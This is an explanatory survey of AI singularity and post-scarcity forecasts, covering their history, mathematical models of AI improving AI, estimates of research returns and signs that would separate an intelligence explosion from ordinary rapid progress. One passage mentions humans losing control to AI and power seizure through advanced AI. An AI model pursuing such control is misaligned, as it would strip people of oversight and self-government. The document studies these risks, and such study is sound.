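# AI Singularity and Post-Scarcity Forecasts, and the Signs That Would Tell Them from Ordinary Rapid Progress

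## What the singularity and post-scarcity forecasts say

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes technical change so fast that it transforms human life and makes forecasts based on the past unreliable. Post-scarcity is a predicted state in which most of the goods and services people want cost almost nothing and few people need to work to obtain them. Many forecasters expect the singularity to lead to post-scarcity, as AI speeds up first its own development and then the rest of science and industry.

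People have discussed versions of the singularity and post-scarcity since the 1950s, mostly as speculation. By October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was telling an audience of economists and bankers that the singularity was already under way (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). Others see the same AI systems as fast progress of a familiar kind, which comes from companies adding computing power and staff. The forecasts differ, so evidence that bears on one may not bear on another.

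### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest passage that later writers usually cite is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on as before. The words are Ulam's one-sentence summary of the conversation, though writers often print them as von Neumann's own, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

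In a lecture at IBM, the British statistician Irving John Good (1959) laid out most of the modern forecast in a few sentences. He said that engineers could use a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination. He also expected the transition to be very short, because he guessed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to some critical size.

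The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote the line tend to drop.

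"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises show that a better machine is possible, but not how much better it would be or how long it would take to build. If each generation were 10% better than the last but took twice as long to develop, machines would keep designing better machines, yet progress would still become very slow.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to Good's idea. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he dates his first attempt in print to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that spread the term, argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials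 much faster again would bring a similar jump, and they could also create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. Vinge called this a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also noticed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge thought the superhuman mind was essential, and that without it the world would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", an early description of the outcome that sceptics now expect.

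The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its widest audience and put dates on it. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his version, progress compounds because each generation of technology helps to make the next, so no single decisive machine is needed. People fail to notice because compounding starts small. He gives the example of a lake whose lily pads double every few days. When they cover less than 1% of the surface, the owner sees no danger, yet seven more doublings (a 128-fold increase) cover the whole lake.

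Kurzweil placed the world of 2005 near the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. This part of the argument is weak because an exponential curve has no knee. It has the same shape everywhere, and the apparent bend moves if the graph's vertical scale changes. A feeling that change has suddenly become steep is therefore poor evidence that the process itself has changed.

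### Three claims under one word

By 2009 the word had collected so many senses that Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine of them. One is a runaway growth of intelligence. Another is nearly the opposite: the moment when technological growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Most usage falls into three groups, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had set out in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute:

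- Accelerating change (Kurzweil). Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions will arrive.
- The event horizon (Vinge). Minds smarter than human will make the future different in kind. In its strong form, nobody can predict anything about the world after that point.
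- The intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. In its strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

The mild forms of these forecasts support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 means predicting a world that Vinge called unpredictable, and assuming that smarter designers would not change the trend. So if AI capability stayed on its present exponential for another ten years, that would be evidence for Kurzweil's forecast and against Good's.

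In his speech, Clark used "singularity" to mean a drastic speed-up of science as a whole. A month earlier he had put his name to a paper with a narrower subject, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* In it, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though it was probably getting close. Clark's statement and the paper's can both be true because they are about different things.

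### Growth in small numbers

Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount each year. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage each year, and under super-exponential growth, that percentage keeps rising.

| Year | Linear (+10 a year) | Exponential (+10% a year) | Super-exponential (+10%, then 20%, 30%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
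| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 240 |

The three are identical after one year, and after two years a measurement error of 10% would hide the difference between them. This is a large part of why people can disagree about the early stages of a process that would become obvious later.

Economic growth rates are easiest to compare by doubling time. Output that grows 2% a year doubles in 35 years, or about twice in a lifetime. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years and grows almost 14-fold in a decade. Economists who write about AI often call growth above roughly 30% a year "explosive". World output now grows about 3% a year.

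The singularity that forecasters describe is different from a mathematical singularity, a point at which a model's curve would reach infinity at a finite date. Critics sometimes confuse the two and dismiss the forecast because nothing can become infinite. If AI capability doubles in one year, again in half a year, then in a quarter, and so on, the times add up to two years, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into two years. If the doublings instead take a year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, growth is still super-exponential, but the times add up without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity at any date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) stresses that a whole family of growth curves behaves like the second case. Where a model does have a singularity, Ord thinks it marks where the model must break down, since some limit that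 the equations leave out would take over first. Kurzweil also wrote that growth rates would be extreme but "still finite".

### The chain from AI research to daily life

Put together, the modern forecast runs through six steps:

1. AI systems take over most or all of the work of AI research.
2. AI progress accelerates as a result.
3. Science and technology in general accelerate.
4. Robots and automated industry turn the new designs into physical production.
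5. Goods and services become abundant.
6. Daily life changes for everyone.

The first step, recursive self-improvement, has been happening for years under Ord's definition, which covers any process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, even if humans still do nearly all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is a much stronger case, in which this process makes AI progress accelerate sharply. Chan and colleagues name four things that could keep recursive self-improvement from leading to an intelligence explosion: new ideas may get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

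*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest argument for the third step, forecasting a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the systems become about ten times cheaper to run each year. Together, these trends would let the "population" of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI effort matches human effort, total research effort would grow very rapidly. The calculation extends trends that companies were already sustaining with human researchers and purchased hardware, so science could speed up a great deal even if the second step failed and AI progress never accelerated.

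The acceleration may not reach every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more of it in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Chan and colleagues say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialised materials take time.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes separate feedback loops for AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is the fastest because it requires only training new models, while chip production is the slowest because it requires building new factories. A forecaster can therefore be right about software progress but wrong by many years about physical production.

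The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, doubts that rapid change spreads as far as the later steps require. Reposting a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, he recalled that his copy had taken six weeks to arrive by post from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for the steamship, even though anyone online could by then download shelves of books in minutes. He suggests that AI may radically change a few activities, such as coding and mathematics, while many others barely change. He thinks this currently looks a bit more plausible than an AI takeover of the economy, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

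Daily life under abundance would also depend on who holds power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think abundance could give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy, but warn that whoever controls the technology might seize power. Some insiders expect humans to lose control altogether. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI lab told her he saw no option except rule by a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God", which he preferred to everyone's death.

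If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all six holding would be only 26%. These figures are only an illustration, and some steps can hold without the one before, as the third shows. But evidence for one step is not automatically evidence for the next.

### The rival hypothesis, and what counts as a sign

The serious alternative to the forecast is ordinary rapid progress, in which AI keeps improving fast, perhaps at a steady exponential rate, because companies keep adding computing power and researchers. AI tools may help, and may even raise the rate of progress once, but they do not set off a self-sustaining acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth in computing power for the largest training runs at about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Growth at that rate can produce startling new systems every few months even if AI progress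 does not keep accelerating itself.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proposes that the loop is self-sustaining if AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. Companies won't freeze their budgets to test this hypothetical, so observers have to check indirectly whether results are growing faster than the growth in inputs can explain.

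A proposed sign is therefore informative only if self-sustaining acceleration and ordinary rapid progress would produce different readings. In his 1965 paper, Good insisted on the statistical principle behind this, that a rational person combines an initial probability with the "weight of evidence". Suppose someone gives self-sustaining acceleration a 20% chance, and a new AI system then breaks a record that both hypotheses made 90% likely. The estimate should stay at 20%, however impressive the record. Now suppose AI progress speeds up while growth in computing power and staff slows down, which was 60% likely under self-sustaining acceleration but only 20% likely under ordinary progress. This evidence favours acceleration three to one, so the estimate should rise to about 43%.

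Some signs are leading indicators, visible before a change takes hold, and others are lagging indicators, visible only afterwards. Chan and colleagues suggest detecting the onset of an intelligence explosion by measuring the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of AI progress, for instance in the efficiency of algorithms. Economy-wide output, wages and prices would respond much later. The same sign can be lagging for one change and leading for another, as faster AI progress is for the automation of research by AI and for faster economic growth, respectively.

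Leading indicators give more warning, but they are easier to misread, because a later link in the chain may still fail. They are also harder for outsiders to see, because AI companies use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research before anyone outside noticed.

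## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

When AI systems do AI research, better systems supply more research effort, which speeds up progress, but each further discovery is harder to make, which slows it down. Economists modeled the second effect decades ago to explain ordinary technological growth, and forecasters have since added the first. The basic models are simple enough to work through by hand, and in them, whether progress would take off depends on a few measurable numbers.

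### Three kinds of growth from one equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The simplest feedback model makes the speed of improvement depend on A itself:

dA/dt = k · A^r′

The left side is the amount A gains per unit of time, k is a constant, and the exponent r′ sets the strength of the feedback. (Ord calls this exponent r, but most authors use r for a ratio introduced below.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k · A^(r′−1). So each time A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^(r′−1).

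- If r′ is below 1, growth slows with every doubling. At r′ = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. A still rises without limit, but more slowly than an exponential.
- If r′ is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is exponential growth.
- If r′ is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so the curve has a mathematical singularity.

Three curves start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year. Each rises at a rate proportional to its current value raised to a fixed exponent. After nine years, the curve with exponent 0.5 has reached 2.1, the exponential curve (exponent 1) has reached 2.5, and the curve with exponent 2 has reached 10. The third curve becomes infinite a year later.

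### Letting AI supply the researchers

A bare exponent does not explain where the feedback comes from. Most current models start from a research equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. At λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 62% faster, because some of them repeat each other's work or struggle to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes the exponent on A less than 1, so growth must slow. Jones argues that technology has still grown steadily because the number of researchers kept growing. In this model, ordinary progress is steady growth that lasts as long as the inputs grow.

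Automation changes L. If AI systems do all the research, the labour supply is the computing power that runs them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting L = C · A into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with exponent r′ = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, a condition forecasters usually state as r = λ/β > 1. An intelligence explosion that comes from better algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware is called a software intelligence explosion.

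The ratio r, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers, more than enough for the next doubling of effort. At r = 0.5, doubling the effort makes the software only 41% more efficient, which is less than the next doubling requires.

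### A worked example

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three subfields of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

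| Doubling of software quality | Length of this doubling (months) | Total time (months) | Total time at a steady 4.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 27.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 40.5 |

In this model, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Progress is only twice as fast as at the start when half the time has gone, and ten times as fast when 90% has gone, after about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. Over the first year, software quality rises about 13-fold, compared with about 6-fold if the pace had stayed constant. Someone watching the first six or nine months of a real software intelligence explosion could easily mistake it for a good year of ordinary progress.

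Chan and colleagues stop at the tenfold speed-up. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) continued the calculation with the same numbers and found that the curve reaches infinity after about 16.7 months. That seems to come before the tenfold speed-up because "4.5 months" means different things in the two calculations. Li and colleagues used it to set the initial growth rate, and because growth speeds up immediately, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, the curve reaches infinity after 19.0 months.

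Whether the curve explodes depends on the ratio of λ to β, but when it explodes also depends on their sizes. A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Duplicated work would have the opposite effect. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1 in their versions. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the 16.7 months would become about 23.

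Nobody in this literature takes either figure as a literal date. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems one after another, that hardware speed is limited, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The calculation also assumes complete automation from the first day and ample data and computing power for experiments. Li and colleagues call their numbers illustrations. When they modeled progress as random discoveries that each double software quality, the middle 90% of explosion dates ranged from about 10 to 32 months. Curves of this shape have also predicted dates poorly in the past. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to one or two thousand years of world population data, and it wrongly showed the population becoming infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

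### Feedback comes in rounds

The equations so far treat the feedback as continuous, so slightly better software immediately does research slightly faster. Ord argues that this assumption produces the singularity. In reality, a person or an AI system has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, perhaps train that system for months, and put it to work. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. He compares the process to audio feedback from a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the howl builds in steps about a tenth of a second apart. Those steps are too short for most listeners to notice, so a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but for AI the steps can last months.

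If every round takes at least some minimum time, say a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gain per round becomes. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite total. The only other requirement is that the gains add up without limit, which even the same small gain every round would achieve. Shortening the rounds therefore matters far more than making each one more productive.

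Ord illustrates this with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the model, AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The model has a singularity because the doubling time keeps halving, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

Ord thinks real generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Others take months, such as designing a better training process. A few take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software tools around itself, but these affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and their gains would soon run out. Li and colleagues also found that adding any fixed delay to the standard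 equation removes the singularity.

Progress can still be fast without a singularity. In the delayed model of Li and colleagues, with r at 1.39, the cumulative number of doublings eventually grows by about 39% per delay period. With a three-month delay, that number would nearly quadruple every year.

Rising growth rates therefore do not prove a mathematical singularity. In Ord's example, a capability measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate kept climbing by ten points a month, the measure would be about 310 times higher after a year but still finite. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. Ord considers this fast enough to bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

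Ord finds it plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed. The growth rate would climb while AI shortens the rounds, then hold steady at a much higher level once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Finally, progress would level off near some ceiling. An observer who arrived after the growth rate had stopped climbing would see a steady exponential, which is also what ordinary rapid progress looks like. To tell the two apart, the observer would need to consider how high the growth rate is as well as whether it is still rising.

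Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar view in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a model that borrows the "reproduction number" from the study of epidemics. Here the number compares how much an improvement adds to later research productivity with how much harder the next improvement has become. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. In the basic version, extra computing power or staff speeds up both sides of the comparison and leaves the number unchanged. A rich company could therefore improve its systems quickly while below 1, and a company just above 1 might show nothing unusual for some time, so fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Because laboratories also learn from each other, the industry as a whole could be above 1 while every company was below it.

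### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's version, each year AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient and staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. These are logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, which give an r of 1.07. The rates are so close that a modest error in either could put r below 1.

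Tadepalli compares this result with earlier ones. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers computer chess, and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers several fields. Davidson and Houlden chose a range for *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) gives another.

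| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several domains | None given | 1–4 |

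Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of the five, the estimate for language models, has a range that excludes values below 1. The evidence leans towards acceleration after full automation but is far from conclusive.

Several problems could shift all these figures together. The most serious is that the data come from years when computing power grew very fast. Some innovations help mainly in large systems, so gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses as one of four inputs, explained a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale supplied a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6-fold that would have appeared at any scale. If only that remainder continued on fixed hardware, r would be about 0.1. This is the pessimistic extreme, but it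 shows how much the estimates depend on what software research achieves when computing power stops growing, which cannot be determined from the historical record.

Other problems bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out better tools around a model and improvements made after its main training run. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort crudely, by counting published authors in each field. Economists have tested the research equation only on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether it still holds when the workforce grows a hundredfold.

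### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

The standard model treats research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, all of which a project needs. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the automated tasks come to need almost no computing power, and the speed at which humans do the remaining tasks limits research. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. A software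 intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency, and in the long run the lower of the two returns determines the outcome. An explosion can happen without full automation if the share of work that only humans can do shrinks fast enough.

The efficiency returns are the 1.07 above. The capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and take more steps to estimate. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. Given how task lengths vary in METR's collection, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing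 power. The sharp cut-off is the weakest of these steps, because short tasks can be hard for reasons unrelated to their length.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are old, noisy and drawn from ranges the author had to choose. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations.

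This makes how efficiently AI systems work more important to watch than what they can do. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. A new system that performs impressive research tasks is weak evidence of a coming explosion, because the capability condition probably holds already.

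### The feedback loop in 2026

Most estimates of r are for a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether today's partly automated research already sustains its own acceleration. It models a loop in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI raises research output, and more research output makes algorithms more efficient. Each link has a strength, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises 1%. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the product of these strengths must exceed 1 after adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

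Based on existing data, the loop would be self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use the gains that engineers report to estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it appears to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues base their similar judgement on this calculation. The estimate is rough, and engineers may overestimate or underestimate their own productivity.

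Crossing the threshold would not guarantee that the acceleration lasts. Suppose that the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI research makes only one of them cheaper. The total falls quickly at first, but once the improved process costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly all of the total and progress stalls. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work, so the wider economy changes little.

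### How many years of progress might fit into one

Since no real growth curve reaches infinity, it is more useful to ask how much progress an explosion would deliver before it hit limits. Davidson and Houlden modelled this with three main inputs: how much AI progress speeds up when AI first takes over all the research, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it hits a ceiling. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These probabilities are informed guesses, since nobody has measured the first or third input.

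The ceiling on software improvement affects how much time an explosion would save. With the growth rates in the table above, nine doublings, or about a 500-fold improvement, take 17 months instead of 40. If software could improve no further, the explosion would bring progress forward by just under two years. If software could double 20 times, or improve about a millionfold, seven and a half years of progress would take 19 months. The first 17 months would look the same in both cases, so early measurements of the pace could not show where the ceiling was.

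### Computing power and experiments

AI research depends partly on experiments, which need chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other preparatory work, and only 10% to final training runs. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers without adding chips. If a million AI researchers had to share the machines that a thousand people already kept busy, most of them would be waiting. If experiments take up half of a project's time and nothing speeds them up, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace.

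How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues take the same evidence to mean that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

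Forethought replies that better algorithms have always made experiments and training runs cheaper too, so the bottleneck could keep easing as software improves. This argument partly fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models. The same algorithms make those models more powerful for the same money, so a test at one-tenth of the largest scale still uses one-tenth of the largest budget. The reply therefore also depends on small experiments being able to predict what will work in large systems. Researchers have had some success with this, because performance often follows smooth curves from very small models upwards. But the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones, so a laboratory that ran only small tests might have undervalued it. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully or find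 improvements that need no experiments, but nobody knows how much this would help.

Training time also limits how quickly AI can improve AI. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between generations when an improvement requires a new model. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, and more efficient training would let them reach a given standard sooner. It is again unclear how far these methods can go.

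Tadepalli's model and the simple equation that gave 16.7 months both leave out computing power for experiments. They therefore show what AI labour could do if experiments never held it back. A real explosion would be harder to achieve because it would also need enough computing power to run those experiments.

If the objection is right, automated researchers might produce a one-time gain, but AI progress would then follow the supply of chips, which Cunningham and colleagues report is growing about 3.3-fold a year. This would be ordinary rapid progress, though it could be hard to tell from the early part of an explosion while chips remain this plentiful.

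### What the models say to measure

According to Tadepalli's analysis, the most valuable number to measure is how fast the cost of running AI falls at a fixed level of performance. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and most concern the cost of training a model, but the cost of running it determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The rate of decline is of little use without a measure of how fast research inputs grew. If efficiency improves faster in a year when staff and computing power also grew faster, r, which relates the two growth rates, may not have changed.

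Measuring those inputs properly means splitting them into human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the third. They also ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would help replace the rough 9% figure with a measurement.

Ord wants laboratories to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and for the later stage in which models learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. A steady fall in those times would be better evidence that the loop is speeding up than a rising test score. Burtsev would track how much of each improvement survives review, testing and training and makes the next system better at research. An AI system may produce thousands of promising ideas, but those that cannot be tested for lack of chips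 do not improve the next system.

Ordinary capability tests don't directly measure any of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tests may not reflect how much research AI automates, and proposes tracking the extent of automation and its effects instead.

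## Long-run growth and economic models of an AI explosion

Faster AI research would change ordinary life only if the acceleration spread to the production of goods, services and ideas in general. For most of history, growth slowly sped up because a larger population produced more ideas and better technology fed a larger population. That feedback loop later stopped, and economists use models of AI to study whether machines could restart it.

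### A curve that reached infinity in November 2026

For the 1960 population forecast mentioned in the last section, von Foerster and his colleagues gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In the formula that fitted them best, the population was close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left before a critical date. The fitted date was in late 2026, and the formula's typical error was about 7%.

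On such a curve, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, so it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population because he thought some form of control would limit population growth first. The 1960 paper proposed bringing the average number of children per family to just above two.

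For decades the curve did well on data collected after it was published. A 1987 article in *Science*, which Stuart Umpleby lists among the follow-ups, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, about halfway to the 2026 date. It then quickly fell behind. For the start of 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, but the actual population was under 8 billion.

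The growth rate showed the forecast failing much earlier than the total did. It peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year. Because it had exceeded the formula's rate until then, the total stayed on or above the curve for roughly another 25 years. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3% a year, while the actual rate was about 1.5% and falling. Someone who checked only the total would have kept confirming the forecast long after the process behind it had changed.

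The stated error of five and a half years was also misleading. It covered the uncertainty in the date if the formula was right, but not the chance that the formula would stop applying. Even if the formula was right, the data constrained the date less than the stated error implied. With the interactive chart in *End of the world in 2026?*, a reader can move the singularity to about 2100, adjust the exponent slightly, and still get a reasonable match to the data.

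### People, ideas and more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described a mechanism that would produce such a curve. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people instead of richer people, because populations grew until food per head fell back to subsistence level. Larger populations also had more ideas, which everyone could use once someone had found them. So technology improved faster as the population grew, which in turn let the population grow faster.

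In the simplest version, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. In von Foerster's fit, a population of half a billion grows by about 0.3% a year, one billion by 0.55% and two billion by 1.1%. This relationship is the feedback equation from the last section with an exponent of 2, so it has a mathematical singularity.

The loop depends on extra output leading to more people. As countries grew richer, families had fewer children. New ideas still raised incomes, but higher incomes no longer increased the number of people who could have ideas. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) link this change to world output growth, which stopped rising around the middle of the 20th century as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. The theory also implies that long-run economic growth should be of the same order as the fastest population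 growth, a few per cent a year, which matches the historical record.

Support for Kremer's account is moderate. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge reasonable debate about how well such models fit the distant past and how reliable the data are. Other accounts of economic history give more weight to culture and institutions. Still, if the loop did drive the long acceleration, the steady growth of the past century reflects a missing link in that loop, which makes it weaker evidence that growth must always be steady.

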